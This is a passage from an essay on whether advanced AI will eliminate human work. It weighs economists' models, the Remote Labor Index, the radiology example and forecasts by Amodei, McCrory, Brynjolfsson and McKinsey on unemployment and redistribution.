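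Two replies dispute Restrepo's assumptions. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) supposes that some essential physical tasks are impossible to automate, so people remain necessary however much computing there is. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the scarce resource will be people's ability to check AI's work, along with their ability to decide what it should do and accept liability. The second reply fits the evidence from software, where checking already limits output. But checking is also a task, and if AI learns to do it reliably, people will keep only the parts of this work that law or custom reserves for them.

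### Work that customers want a person to do

Brynjolfsson and McAfee thought the desire for human contact was the strongest reason to expect work to survive. People go to plays and sporting events to see other people perform, and regulars at a bar go partly for the company. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic" for jobs that society reserves for people, such as priest and judge. They found that enough of these jobs could keep wages growing even if machines could do everything.

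Workers' total pay could rise even if work that only people could do made up less than half of the economy. If output rose tenfold and a fifth of all spending went on such work, workers' pay would equal twice today's output. They now receive a little over half of today's output, so their total pay would more than triple.

Restrepo doubts that people's preference for human workers is so strong. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if an AI system matched the best therapists in the world, knew the patient perfectly and was available at any hour, and whether parents would refuse a better diagnosis for a sick child because it lacked the human touch. This is convincing for medicine, where patients mostly want to get well, but less so for sport or theatre, where people pay to see the performer. In those fields, though, a few stars can serve a huge audience.

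### Who would own the machines?

Unlike horses, people can live on what they own. But Brynjolfsson and McAfee cited the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorer half of every known society has owned little more than 5 per cent of its wealth. If labour earned nothing and income were distributed in proportion to wealth, the poorer half would receive about 5 per cent of all income, and their average income would be a tenth of the average for everyone. If output had risen tenfold, that would match today's average income, but many people in this half own nothing, and much of what the others own produces no income.

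Sharing the gains would be affordable. If the economy were ten times as large as today's, a 10 per cent tax could pay everyone today's average income. Brynjolfsson and McAfee suggested a "robot dividend", similar to the dividend Alaska pays from its oil fund, which residents voted by two to one to set up. Each eligible resident received $1,884 in 2014. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource. Fortune (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, favours a progressive tax and has told billionaires that they will get a bad one "designed by a mob" if they do not support a good one.

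The obstacle is the political trap Brynjolfsson described in 2022. People could still vote, but they might need to use their votes before they lost their bargaining power.

### How close is the premise?

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is one of the best measures of how close AI is to doing whole jobs. It tests AI agents on real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and counts how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, a sixteenfold rise in 13 months.

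Suppose a client gives an agent 100 such projects, each of which would take a freelancer a day. Checking each result takes a fifth of a day, and a person has to redo every failed project.

| Success rate | Days of checking | Days of redoing | Total days of human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 per cent | 20 | 97.5 | 117.5 |
| 41.3 per cent | 20 | 58.7 | 78.7 |
| 95 per cent | 20 | 5 | 25 |

Using the agent would have wasted time in 2025 but saved a fifth of the work in 2026. An agent can therefore improve for years without affecting anyone's job and then quickly start to do so. ZDNET's *New MIT jobs report* (2026) describes a study projecting that by 2029 AI could succeed at most of the tasks studied 80 to 95 per cent of the time, though only at a minimally sufficient quality.

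The index does not measure the share of jobs that AI can do. It leaves out physical work and work that must be done in person. It also covers only work that a client has already separated from other work and described in a brief, whereas the economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu, quoted in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, describe most jobs as bundles of tasks that have to be done together. The index also does not track whether any freelancers have lost work.

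Radiology is the usual example of the difference between automating a task and automating a job. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better within five or perhaps ten years. American regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI products for medical imaging, but there is a shortage of radiologists, partly because the population is ageing. Besides reading scans, radiologists compare them with a patient's history, decide what is urgent and sign the report.

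### What forecasters expect

In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. Its main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one leading laboratory. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published the same month, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan also expected rapid progress, but argued that people and organisations will set the pace of AI's effects. They see a widening gap between AI's performance on work that is easy to verify and on open-ended work. The two forecasts are compatible, because AI could surpass experts in 2027 and still take many years to change most workplaces. Radiology supports the view of Kapoor and his co-authors, although AI that could do a radiologist's whole job would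 test it harder.

In the best-known forecast about jobs, published in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. Those job losses seem too small to raise unemployment that much. The Burning Glass Institute counts about 32 million white-collar jobs in the United States. If a fifth are entry-level and half of those disappear, 3.2 million people lose their jobs, which adds about two percentage points to unemployment. A much broader definition, covering about 100 million managers, professionals, and office and sales workers, gives an increase of about six points, which would bring unemployment to 10 per cent only if none of the people who lost their jobs found other work.

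Amodei has changed his emphasis several times since then, according to *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026). In January 2026 he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May he made the bottleneck argument that if AI does 90 per cent of a job, the other 10 per cent expands to fill people's time and makes them ten times as productive. That protects employment only if customers buy ten times as much. If the elasticity of demand were 0.5, 32 per cent of the jobs would remain by the formula for the cloth industry. In June he said that lasting job loss might be an intrinsic property of the technology.

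Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, is much less worried. In July 2026 he wrote that he did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. He pointed out that Claude does not handle all the tasks of any occupation on the government's list, and that people who know their field get more out of it. His evidence is better than Amodei's for the next year or two, but it describes the AI of 2026. He accepts that if AI starts to automate innovation, standard economic models allow for much more extreme outcomes.

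Brynjolfsson has moved furthest from the Great Decoupling. In the August 2026 interview that Slashdot quotes, he predicted "enormously more capable AI" by 2030, faster productivity growth and an unemployment rate that "looks unremarkable". He reasons that gains from a technology arrive years after the investment, and that firms can use AI to expand employment as well as output, but he expects continuing harm to people starting their careers. He largely agrees with Amodei about how capable AI will become, but disagrees about what employers will do with it. His forecast partly depends on governments and firms making the choices he recommends. The forecast would be wrong if unemployment reached even the bottom of Amodei's range.

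In the McKinsey report *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) also expect the American economy to create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. They estimate that 6 to 16 million workers will have to change occupation, with a central estimate of about 11 million, or 7 per cent of people with jobs. Only about one in seven of them could do so with little or no retraining. These estimates depend on assumptions about how quickly firms adopt AI, which is where the other forecasters disagree.

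McAfee, once the more pessimistic of the two authors, has recently warned about a narrower problem than a shortage of jobs. *MIT AI expert warns automating Gen Z entry-level jobs could backfire* (Fore, 2026) reports his view that automating routine office work too fast destroys the "apprenticeship ladder", and that companies which stop hiring young people lose their keenest users of AI. McAfee co-founded a company that advises businesses on what they gain from AI, so he has an interest in how they use it. His advice makes sense only if companies will still need skilled people in ten or twenty years, which they would not in a world of cheap androids.
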